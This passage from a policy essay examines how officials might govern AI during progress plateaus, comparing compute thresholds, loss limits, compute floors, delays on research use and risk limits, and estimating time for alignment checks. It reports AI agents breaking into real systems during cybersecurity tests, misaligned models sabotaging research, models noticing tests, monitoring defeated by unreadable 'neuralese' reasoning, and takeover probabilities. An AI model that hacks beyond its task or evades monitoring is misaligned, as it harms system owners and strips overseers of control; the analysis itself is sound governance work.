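California's summaries of internal risk come closest to an early warning, because they can cover models that nobody outside the company has seen. But neither California nor the EU requires developers to publish their pretraining loss or report how much their research has sped up. A small trial of a new method would also use far too little compute to reach either jurisdiction's threshold.

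Securities law has also been a source of information, because a company that offers shares to the public must tell investors about important risks. Cotra noticed that Anthropic wrote in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company's policy defines dramatic acceleration as observed or expected progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

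More disclosure would help, and METR (2026) noted in July that laboratories could release more data relevant to AI's effect on AI research. The data might not settle whether progress will accelerate or plateau. CSET warns that people who disagree on this question also start from different assumptions about how research works, so each side may be able to fit new data into its own view. CSET still recommends better access to such indicators because the existing evidence is inadequate.

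### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

An oversight plan based on the wrong diagnosis would have its evaluators and inspectors watching the wrong places.

| | Ideas are the real limit | Chips are the real limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials plan for scarce ideas** | Evaluators inside laboratories can see a new method in trials and prepare to test the models that use it. | Evaluators find little for years, companies complain about the intrusion, and officials may overlook new capacity until it is running. |
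| **Officials plan for scarce chips** | Officials watch factories while a laboratory tries a new method on chips it already has. Their first warning may be a finished model. | Officials see new capacity coming and can schedule tests to match. |

Planning for scarce chips when ideas are the limit looks like the worse mistake. Officials might see that no large chip factory will open for two years and move most of their evaluators to other work. If a laboratory then found the missing method, it could have a much more capable model within months, perhaps before the officials had brought any of them back. METR needed eleven weeks for its assessment even with Anthropic's cooperation, and a large training run may take only three or four months.

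The opposite mistake mostly wastes money and goodwill, and since a chip shortage usually eases in steps, officials would have some time to correct it. It can still do lasting harm. If officials ignored construction, a huge amount of compute might come into use in places they had no arrangements to monitor. Years of false alarms about breakthroughs could also make it harder to get anyone to respond when one happens.

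How sure officials need to be about the cause of a plateau depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that ideas are the limit, a the harm from wrongly planning for scarce chips, and b the harm from wrongly planning for scarce ideas. Planning for scarce ideas has the lower expected harm when p × a is greater than (1 − p) × b, which means p is greater than b/(a + b). If the first mistake is four times as harmful as the second, officials should plan for scarce ideas whenever they think there is more than a 20% chance that ideas are the limit. The factor of four is only an illustration, but with a similar ratio, officials would need to be very sure that chips were the limit before they stopped watching the laboratories.

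Officials will rarely be sure whether progress has stalled for lack of ideas or lack of chips, which is the main argument for a single plan that works in either case. The tests are easy to confuse, and the limit can change while officials are still arguing about it. The worst shortage moved from packaging to power and then to chips within about three years. A combined plan also needn't cost twice as much. Counting factories, power connections and data centres is fairly cheap because most of the information is public. The expensive part is a permanent team with a legal right to see a few confidential numbers from each large laboratory, such as the loss of new base models, the results of scaling up fixed recipes, and the share of compute that goes to experiments.

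Under such a plan, officials would agree in advance on the changes that trigger closer testing. One trigger could be the loss of a laboratory's models falling as much in one quarter as it did in the previous year. Another could be a sudden increase in a company's available compute. Officials could act on either without first deciding why progress had stalled. Some triggers would be false alarms, as GPT-4.5 would have been, so the first response should be small, perhaps a few weeks of extra tests on the new model. Officials would still need a diagnosis before taking more drastic steps, because restricting new chips does little about a method that already runs on old ones.

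## What control of chips can do in each plateau

A government that wants to influence AI development can control chips more easily than ideas or data, since a researcher can take an idea to a new employer and anyone can copy a data set. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why chips are easier to control. Governments can detect chips in large numbers, because they fill whole buildings and draw enormous amounts of power. Governments can also keep chips from a particular buyer, and they can count them. Finally, so few firms make chips that a handful of rules can cover nearly the whole supply.

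Governments can use control of chips in two ways. They can withhold chips or restrict their use to slow the growth of AI capability, as the United States does with export controls. They can also use the size of a training run to decide which models need checking, even if they don't want to slow development, as Californian and European laws do with compute thresholds. How well each approach works depends on whether ideas or chips are scarce.

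### Chips as a brake

Controlling chips slows AI progress most when developers are already short of them. In the equations of Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of capability, because it reduces both training and experiments. A shortage also gives governments leverage. If every developer is waiting for deliveries, a government can require safety tests or access for inspectors before a company gets a place in the queue, and a company that refuses can't buy the chips elsewhere.

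When chips are plentiful, cutting deliveries barely affects what researchers can do that year, since they already have more hardware than their methods can use well. To slow them down, a government would have to restrict chips already installed. That is much harder than stopping a shipment, because it requires inspectors in data centres or mechanisms on the chips themselves.

Limiting new chips during a software-limited plateau could still make the eventual jump smaller. If governments held growth in the world's chip stock to 1.5-fold a year, the stock would grow 3.4-fold in three years instead of 36-fold, and whoever found the missing method would have about a tenth as much hardware to run it on. But officials would be asking chip makers to give up sales while AI seemed to be making no progress.

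### Whether a cap would slow new ideas

A cap on compute might also delay the missing idea, because researchers need chips for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) investigated how strict such a cap would have to be. Barnett listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers described their training in detail. For each improvement, Barnett added up the compute used to train all the models in the experiments of the paper that introduced it, and recorded how powerful the hardware was. Some papers gave too little information for one figure or the other.

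Barnett then asked how many of these improvements researchers could have developed under a cap on total operations, such as a monthly budget, or a cap on the hardware that one organisation may own. Even very strict caps, set at the number of operations it took to train GPT-2 or at eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half the list. The experiments behind the original Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips.

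A quarter of the improvements needed almost no computation, because they did mathematically identical work faster and researchers didn't have to train a model to check the result. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model across many chips, was tested on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, the number of operations used to develop an algorithmic innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware capacity used grew about 2.1-fold. Computing power per dollar improved only 1.3-fold a year, too slowly to explain this growth. If the trends last until 2028, a typical innovation will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s to develop. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, and they would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.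 Overall, he concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably won't slow it much in rival countries.

The figures probably understate how much compute good ideas take. They cover published successes but not failed experiments, which may use much of a laboratory's research compute. They also leave out reinforcement learning and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But researchers with few chips would use them more carefully, so a cap might rule out fewer ideas than one would estimate from the count.

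Another problem is that the count gives every improvement the same weight. Researchers could have invented the Transformer under even a strict cap, but most of its advantage appears only at large scale. They might not have learned how good it was, and they could not have used it to build anything like a modern model.

The study suggests that withholding chips is a poor way to delay a breakthrough in a software-limited plateau. Eight H100s fit in one server, so a worldwide cap at that level would be close to unenforceable, and researchers could still develop about half of such ideas under it. The study is less informative about a hardware-limited plateau, where researchers already have a backlog of ideas but lack the chips for full-size trials, which Barnett's method mostly leaves out.

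### Compute as a marker

In California and the European Union, developers that train a model above a compute threshold take on duties to report and assess, but the rules don't limit how large a model they may train. The threshold in California's SB 53 is 10²⁶ operations, which includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Any developer above it has to report a critical incident within 15 days, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The heaviest duties fall on developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates, according to the National Law Review. The EU's threshold is lower, at 10²⁵ operations. The New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI, like California's, concern transparency,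 safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

How long such a threshold stays useful depends on how fast methods improve. Suppose that checks should begin at 10²⁶ operations on the day a plateau starts, and that efficiency has been improving 3.5-fold a year, slightly faster than the threefold estimate Barnett uses. The table shows how many operations it would later take to reach the same capability, calculated from assumed rates of improvement rather than measured.

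| Years into the plateau | Efficiency keeps improving 3.5-fold a year | Chips run short and efficiency gains shrink | Ideas run out, then a fiftyfold breakthrough comes after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶, then 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ |

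If algorithms improve steadily, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold about every 22 months. If a frontier training run of at least 10²⁶ operations costs $500 million today, the same capability would cost at most about $1 million in five years, even if chips got no cheaper. Too many organisations could afford that for a government to monitor them all.

Efficiency gains that fast could hardly continue through a true hardware-limited plateau, because they would improve the best models too. With a sensitivity of 0.45, gains of 3.5-fold a year would lengthen the time horizon by about 76% a year on a fixed stock of chips. The third column makes the more realistic assumption that a fixed number of experimental chips adds the same absolute amount of efficiency every year, so the tenfold fall takes about seven years. The marker could still erode faster if researchers short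 of chips concentrated on methods that help small models but do little for large ones.

Officials can deal with gradual erosion by regularly lowering the threshold. California's law provides for this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Legislators would then have to act on the advice, which could take longer than the review.

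If ideas run out, the compute threshold for reporting stays accurate until a breakthrough suddenly makes it too high. A fiftyfold saving like Magic's would make it as outdated as three years of steady gains would. A company could then use 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model as capable as those the law was written for, and would not have to report it until someone changed the rule. An annual review could come most of a year too late. It would be better for the rule to lower the threshold automatically once auditors confirm that a new method reaches the same loss or benchmark score with, say, a fifth of the compute.

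A software-limited plateau also makes compute a poor guide to which models are most capable. If ten times the compute barely improves a model, one trained with 10²⁵ operations is nearly as capable as one trained with 10²⁶, but a compute threshold between the two would trigger checks only on the larger one. Officials could avoid this by setting the threshold where extra compute stops helping, which may be well below the largest runs.

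### Models that already fall below the line

The erosion is already well under way, even without a plateau. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took much less. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and said the pace could increase as AI does more of this research. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. At 3.5-fold a year, a tenfold cut would offset about 22 months of erosion.

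Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so it expects the lower line to affect it more than most of them. That makes the recommendation more credible, though an efficient company also benefits from saying publicly that it needs less compute than others.

The disclosure worried people who had hoped to verify international agreements by monitoring large clusters. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) noted that the figures include reinforcement learning, and asked whether smaller, unmonitored clusters are already enough to build dangerous systems, or soon may be. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers "most" Claude models, and that the strongest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more. If so, the line still catches the best models but misses many that would have been among the best about a year earlier.

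A model that a compute threshold misses can be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law, SB 53, did not cover the attack. McCandlish blames reliance on the compute threshold.

A revenue test like California's $500 million threshold would still cover large companies even if better methods greatly reduced the compute their next model took. But it would miss a small group with a breakthrough, which is the case Byrnes worries about.

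### Who gains first from better methods

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better methods: an access effect, in which more people can afford to reach a given level of capability, and a performance effect, in which developers with a lot of compute can reach a higher level. Developers with the most compute will therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, and everyone else will get them later as costs fall. This delay gives officials some time to learn what is coming by watching a few large companies, and to prepare defences before it spreads.

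This reasoning works well when chips are scarce. More compute still brings more capability, so the companies with the most chips stay ahead, and a method that needs less compute helps them at least as much as it helps anyone else. In a software-limited plateau, the performance effect is close to zero because extra compute adds little capability. Smaller developers can catch up with the leaders, and after a few years the next advance may come from any of a dozen companies in several countries.

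If a breakthrough makes large runs productive again, the owners of the largest data centres regain their lead as soon as they learn about it. But if the new method needs little compute, many groups could use it at the same time, and the discoverer's lead would last only as long as the method stayed secret. Counting chips would then give officials hardly any time to prepare, so they would do better to help laboratories protect their methods from theft.

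### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss would avoid part of this problem, because loss falls when methods improve as well as when developers use more chips. Before going beyond the first limit, developers might have to develop, for example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (proposal quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or other AI systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Pachocki expects that as loss falls further, today's main methods of alignment auditing will become less reliable and models will become more aware that they are being tested.

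A limit at a loss of 0.70, the upper end of the range in which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities, would not have seemed urgent in 2025. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the pace of 2022–2025, but less than five months at the 2026 pace that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated.

Comparing companies is harder because a model's loss is an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 910. If one company's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54. With a limit of 0.70, the second model would seem to have passed it when the first had only just reached it. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would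 make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference. The companies would still need a shared test text, since each now tests on its own code.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises Kaplan's reply for Anthropic, which presented the company's own loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit. First, loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. Second, developers can change the loss by altering the mix of training data or the format of the test. Third, a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models more capable. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, at about 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137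 against o3's 149.

Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. A combination would be harder to game than a single number, but companies would have more to argue about because they would have to agree on how to weight each measure.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on loss would not prevent. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. After measuring each base model's loss and correcting for differences between tokenizers, Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts the finished model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from that loss and the model's release date. The equation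 accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. It implies that scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equal loss (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so capability at a fixed loss rose about 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier.

If the same is true of the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure it is, especially because companies facing a cap would put more effort into everything the cap left out. The estimate could also be too high for them, because developers of open models often train on the outputs of stronger closed models, and the strongest closed models have nothing comparable to learn from. The results hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text or other material instead of code, which makes one doubt about OpenAI's curve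 look smaller.

Researchers at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals on advanced AI, think a loss limit would help but prefer other rules. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of how a company could game the limit. A model that never wrote the letter Z could be brilliant, but its measured loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any word containing that letter. Auditors would notice such a crude trick, but they might find it harder to judge a company that changed its training objective for reasons that could be legitimate.

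Their larger worry is a software overhang, in which companies under the limit would keep finding and storing better training methods. A thief could steal them all, and a company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They still support the limit, if a reasonable third party administers it, because the delay is useful and a first standard can be improved. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted the accumulation of unused methods.

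A loss limit suits a software-limited plateau fairly well. While loss is flat, the limit doesn't hold companies back, so they have little reason to refuse it. If a new pretraining method works, it will show up in the loss however few chips the run used. The limit would fail if the breakthrough was a kind of AI that doesn't learn by predicting text. In a hardware-limited plateau, the limit would catch efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses, but the chip shortage would already be slowing the fall in loss. Most of the remaining risk would come from reinforcement learning and AI systems doing research, and a loss limit restricts neither directly.

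### Floors on compute for customers and safety

Other rules concern what developers do with their chips. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers the American government four options. The simplest is a temporary pause, which officials could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. The project regards this as a stopgap until officials can put one of the other three in place.

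The next option sets minimum shares of compute, or floors, for certain uses. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making its models more capable. To keep companies from evading the rule, the project would forbid them to train on customer data or buy data generated by AI. Auditors with wide access to the companies would check how the chips were used.

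Safety research is hard to distinguish from research that makes models more capable, and companies have an incentive to blur the line. The project would therefore require them to publish, with few exceptions, the code and results of all work done with the compute reserved for safety. A company that used this compute to improve its models would have to share the improvements with its rivals. But too much openness could make the research less useful, because companies would not want to use their best models and methods in it. The project would start by reserving at least about 5% of compute for safety and raise that minimum once the arrangement worked. At 25%, it assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute directly on them.

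Floors would slow progress most when chips are scarce, since they would take compute from researchers who already have too little. In a software-limited plateau they would slow it much less. Companies would already be using most of their chips for customers, so requiring them to use at least 70% that way might change almost nothing. The main effect would come after a breakthrough, when companies could use only a small part of their hardware to exploit the new method.

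But a fixed percentage would become looser as chips accumulated. If a company's stock grew 36-fold during three years without new ideas, 5% of it would be 1.8 times the company's entire original stock. A floor written for a software-limited plateau would have to rise as the stock grew, or come with an absolute limit on the compute used to build more capable models.

Some of the necessary reporting has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, and says the company plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk staff. On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would make large developers publish such figures every month, with independent verification. The bill would also cap the compute they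 use to build more capable systems, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Legislators could still change the bill considerably.

### A delay on models used for research

The project's third option lets companies use a model in their own AI research only after a waiting period, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. This would slow the loop in which each model helps to build the next. It would also delay any attempt by a misaligned model to sabotage research or pass its goals on to its successor. The public would usually get a new model before the company could use it for AI research, the reverse of what happens now. Auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research, which in the project's view they could learn to do with practice. The project recommends either this rule or the floors, but not both.

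The delay is useful in either plateau, although the project did not design it for one. If the best models have hardly improved for nine months, nearly every model worth using is old enough to be allowed, so the rule is almost no burden. When a much better model appears, the delay applies to it without any official having to notice the change or work out its cause. After a breakthrough in methods, researchers would have nine months to study the new model before it could help build another. During that time, people could still improve the method themselves and use it to train larger models on the spare chips. The rule would therefore work better together with a limit on the size of training runs.

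In a hardware-limited plateau, progress could restart without new chips mainly through a software intelligence explosion, which depends on each generation of AI researchers improving the next. The nine-month delay between generations would slow this greatly. The project's modelling also supports the delay, which allows faster progress than the floors do at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones, where the project thinks extra time is worth more.

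### A limit on risk

The last option is to limit risk directly. Several independent assessors, with the same access as employees, would each estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe. The government would average the estimates and require the company to stay below a maximum. The project supposes, for example, that developing AI at full speed would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible takeover by AI systems, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over three companies and a year and a half, 40% is roughly 1% per company per month, which the project calls enormously high. For comparison, American aviation rules allow at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

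Under a risk limit, companies benefit from precautions that don't count under the other rules. A company could stay below the limit by choosing a safer but less efficient design, monitoring its models more closely, or withdrawing a model caught acting against its developers. But the risk figure depends on the judgement of assessors. Companies would lobby them, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Setting the same floor on compute for every company leaves less room for such lobbying and abuse.

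The project prefers this option if officials can carry it out well. A plateau would give them time to train assessors, but it would also produce a long run of low estimates that might be wrong. During a chip shortage, assessors could use construction schedules to decide when to reassess. If ideas were scarce, each estimate would have to include the chance that someone finds the missing method in the coming months and has the chips to use it immediately. Nobody has a good way to calculate that chance. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic also suggest that a new assessment could take most of the time a company takes to train its next model.

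## How much time there is to check alignment before the next jump

A long plateau doesn't guarantee much time to check the model that ends it. Researchers can study existing models for as long as the plateau lasts, but they can't start preparing for the next one until they learn it is coming. They may also have to finish examining it before its developer uses it to build something stronger. If a plateau lasted five years, ended with six weeks' notice, and gave way to a year's worth of progress in one quarter, researchers would have only a few weeks to check the new model.

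Evaluators usually get more warning of new chips than of a new method. The speed of the jump depends on how much compute is ready to use and how much it speeds up research.

### From spare chips to faster research

Suppose a software-limited plateau lasts two years while the world's AI chip capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the average rate since 2022 according to Epoch AI. By the end, developers have about 11 times as much compute as when progress stopped. Someone then finds the missing method, which makes possible an advance that would have taken 12 months on the original chips.

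Eleven times the compute won't make research 11 times as fast, since many experiments must wait for earlier results. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so that four times the compute doubles the speed. By that rule, research goes 3.3 times as fast, and the 12-month advance takes about 3.6 months. The AI Futures Project estimates a larger effect, cited in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, in which ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The advance would then take about 2.3 months.

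The AI Futures Project's figure is for research done by AI systems, where extra chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. If people still do most of the work, the square-root rule is probably more accurate. Both calculations assume that research gets the same share of the chips as before, but many of the new chips may be serving customers. The largest training runs take three to four months, so 2.3 months looks too short for any advance that needs one.

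In a hardware-limited plateau, the extra compute arrives gradually. If deliveries resume and the stock again grows 3.3-fold a year, developers have only 35% more compute after three months, which makes their research 16% faster by the square-root rule. The same advance takes more than nine months. The table also shows results for growth of 2.6-fold a year, the most recent rate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

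| Yearly growth in chips | Rule for research speed | After two years without new ideas | After a chip shortage, as deliveries resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | square root of compute | 3.6 months | 9.4 months |
| 3.3-fold | five times faster per tenfold compute | 2.3 months | 8.7 months |
| 2.6-fold | square root of compute | 4.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 2.6-fold | five times faster per tenfold compute | 3.2 months | 9.2 months |

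The choice of rule hardly affects the result for a chip shortage, because little compute has arrived by the time the advance is complete. A single company could advance somewhat faster than the world overall. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace the advance would take about nine months by the square-root rule. The main exception is the end of a power shortage, when many idle chips can come into use at once.

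### What a month of waiting is worth

Extra time makes the next model safer only if researchers learn something in it. Gan has built a mathematical model of this trade-off, which follows one AI company from the point where AI fully automates software engineering to the point where it beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Catastrophe means that people irreversibly lose control of AI. The hazard, which is the chance per month that this happens given that it hasn't happened yet, is

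λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The term h(F) is the hazard of operating a model of that capability for a month, since a model in use can act against its developers' intentions at any time. The term k(F) is the hazard of each step forward, when the company trains a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Multiplying k(F) by dF/dt, the speed of progress, gives a monthly hazard. S is the stock of safety knowledge, such as ways to align models, look inside them and test them. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves both hazards.

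If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A company that moves more slowly takes the same steps but operates each model for more months, so slowness alone increases the risk. Moving slowly reduces the risk only if the company learns enough about safety in the extra time.

Gan's numbers are illustrative, and Gan describes them as judgments rather than estimates. They follow the AI Futures Project's example, in which regulation cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 40%. The period lasts 18 months at full speed, and the regulation adds about a year. From this Gan infers that a month of safety research, at its usual 5% of the company's compute, removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan also cites much less pessimistic forecasts. One group put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers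 have medians of 5% to 10%.

In this scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when the models are strongest and progress is fastest. A short delay at the beginning therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe by about three percentage points per month, because the company is running a fairly harmless model and can apply what it learns to everything that follows. The benefit shrinks as capability rises. From about month 16, waiting does more harm than good, because the company keeps running a dangerous model and little danger is left for new knowledge to reduce.

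Nobody can choose when a plateau begins. The extra time to check alignment is very valuable if progress stalls while the best models are still weak. But if it stalls just short of the most dangerous level, those models could stay in use for years, and the safest course might be to restrict or withdraw some of them, which Gan's company never does.

### A ceiling and a deadline

Gan mainly asks whether a regulator can promise both that the monthly hazard will stay below a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late. A year is roughly how long a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. In the scenario, the ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 4.9% in all.

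Without any safety knowledge, the hazard of operating the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings. Even if the company used all its compute for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so it would need at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

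Gan also describes a policy that does work if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. The company puts all its compute into safety for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so that path takes an eighth of its chips instead of half, and the rest go to safety. At 69% productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service and get nothing for the first 30 months.

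The weak point in Gan's estimate is that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it were half as productive as Gan assumes, a company that slowed down just enough to stay under the ceiling would need a delay of 25 months instead of 12. If it were a quarter as productive, the company would need 52 months.

A plateau would relax the deadline, because the leading company can wait without losing its lead if the whole industry has stalled for the same reason. But researchers would have to choose projects without knowing whether they had four months or four years, whereas Gan's company knows how long its pause will last, so it can plan a year of research and finish it.

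### When faster steps after a pause are still safer

One of Gan's results seems to contradict the worry about accumulated compute. Suppose the company pauses for 12 months at the beginning while its compute keeps growing, and learns nothing from safety research. The extra year of operating the first model adds 0.028 to H. Afterwards the company has four times the compute and passes through the later levels of capability faster, so it spends less time operating each of the more dangerous models, which lowers H by 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%.

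The result holds only if the model in use during the pause is much less dangerous than the ones that follow. A pause that starts after month 12.8 increases the risk, as would any pause if all models were equally dangerous to operate. Gan also assumes that the danger of a step depends on its size, not on how fast the company takes it. If doubling the speed more than doubles the monthly hazard from steps, catching up quickly can add more risk than it removes.

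That last assumption is doubtful after a software-limited plateau, because many checks take a fixed amount of time. A team that needs eight weeks to investigate a model can keep up if a new one arrives every four months. If research is 3.3 times as fast and a new model arrives every five weeks, the team must skip some models or approve them before it finishes. The same step in capability is then more dangerous than at the slower pace. This is a reason to give Gan's five-point reduction little weight when planning for a breakthrough.

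The benefit of learning is much larger. If the company moves its capability research compute into safety for the first year and then resumes at its original pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. If it instead pauses six weeks later and then resumes with the same share of its enlarged compute, the chance is 20%. By these numbers, how researchers use a pause matters far more than how fast development resumes, though both cases rely on the same assumption about speed.

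When chips are scarce, the company has no extra compute to speed through the dangerous levels later. A year in which it learned nothing would add 0.028 to H, which raises the probability of catastrophe by less than one percentage point.

### Safety research with plentiful and scarce chips

In Gan's scenario, half of the usual safety learning needs no dedicated chips, because a company learns a good deal by watching the models it already operates. The other half rises with the square root of the share of compute used for safety, so a company that raised this share from 5% to 100% would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

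During a software-limited plateau, the company has little use for the half of its compute that normally goes to capability research. If managers moved all of it to safety, learning would be 2.2 times as fast as usual, and 11% of later hazard would remain after a year. If safety kept its usual 5% share, 36% would remain. In a hardware-limited plateau, safety researchers compete for chips with paying customers and with colleagues who have a backlog of promising designs. If they lost every chip, 60% of later hazard would remain after a year.

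A chip shortage could well push companies to give safety research a smaller share of their compute. Epoch AI expects a shortage of compute to raise the price of access to the most capable models. Higher prices would also increase the revenue a company gives up with each large safety experiment. A legal minimum for safety's share of compute would therefore do the most good when chips are short. Plentiful chips don't guarantee safety research, though, because a company can sell the spare capacity.

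Gan's formula probably understates the advantage of plentiful chips in one respect. It makes learning depend on the share of compute that goes to safety, so a company with 11 times the chips learns no faster at the same share. In practice, the extra chips would help safety researchers who want to train many experimental models or study the largest ones in detail.

The formula also overstates the benefit of any long plateau. It has each month of research removing the same fraction of hazard, however long the company has been studying the same model. Three years at the usual share would remove more than 95% of later hazard, which is hard to believe. Researchers would presumably find the easy problems first, and some of the faults that matter may not exist in weaker models. When progress stalls for lack of ideas, researchers may also be short of ideas for making models safe.

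### Whether the checks carry over

These figures assume that what researchers learn about current models will also protect people from later ones. Gan also tries a version in which half of the knowledge becomes useless as capability rises from the bottom of the scale to the top. The year of intensive safety research then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 44 percentage points instead of 60. If stronger models also make safety research up to three times as productive, the best time for the pause moves from the beginning to month 9. Waiting for better models makes sense in that case because early knowledge is harder to produce and more of it is lost.

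After a chip shortage, the next models would probably be larger versions of a known design. Developers already rely on such similarities. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic argued its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a defined scope. In August 2026 the company again used experience with earlier models as one argument that its newest ones were unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which limits this argument.

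Some faults persist from one model to the next. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier system cards, which report on the testing of each new model. Researchers had learned from studying earlier models what kind of trouble to expect, but that knowledge didn't prevent the incidents.

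A new method could make much more of this knowledge useless. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, requires models to reason in ordinary language. A future method might let models reason in "neuralese", long chains of internal numbers that people can't read. Forethought thinks it is probably safer to gain capability from more compute than from new methods, because developers could then run very large models with readable reasoning instead of smaller ones that think in neuralese. If neuralese ended a software-limited plateau, chain-of-thought monitoring would fail just as capability began to jump.

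Logs of a model's actions, limits on what it can access, and tests of its behaviour would still be useful after the change, because they don't depend on how the model works internally. During a software-limited plateau, it would make sense to invest more in these precautions than in tools that fit only the current design. During a hardware-limited plateau, tools for the current design are a better investment, since the next models will probably share that design.

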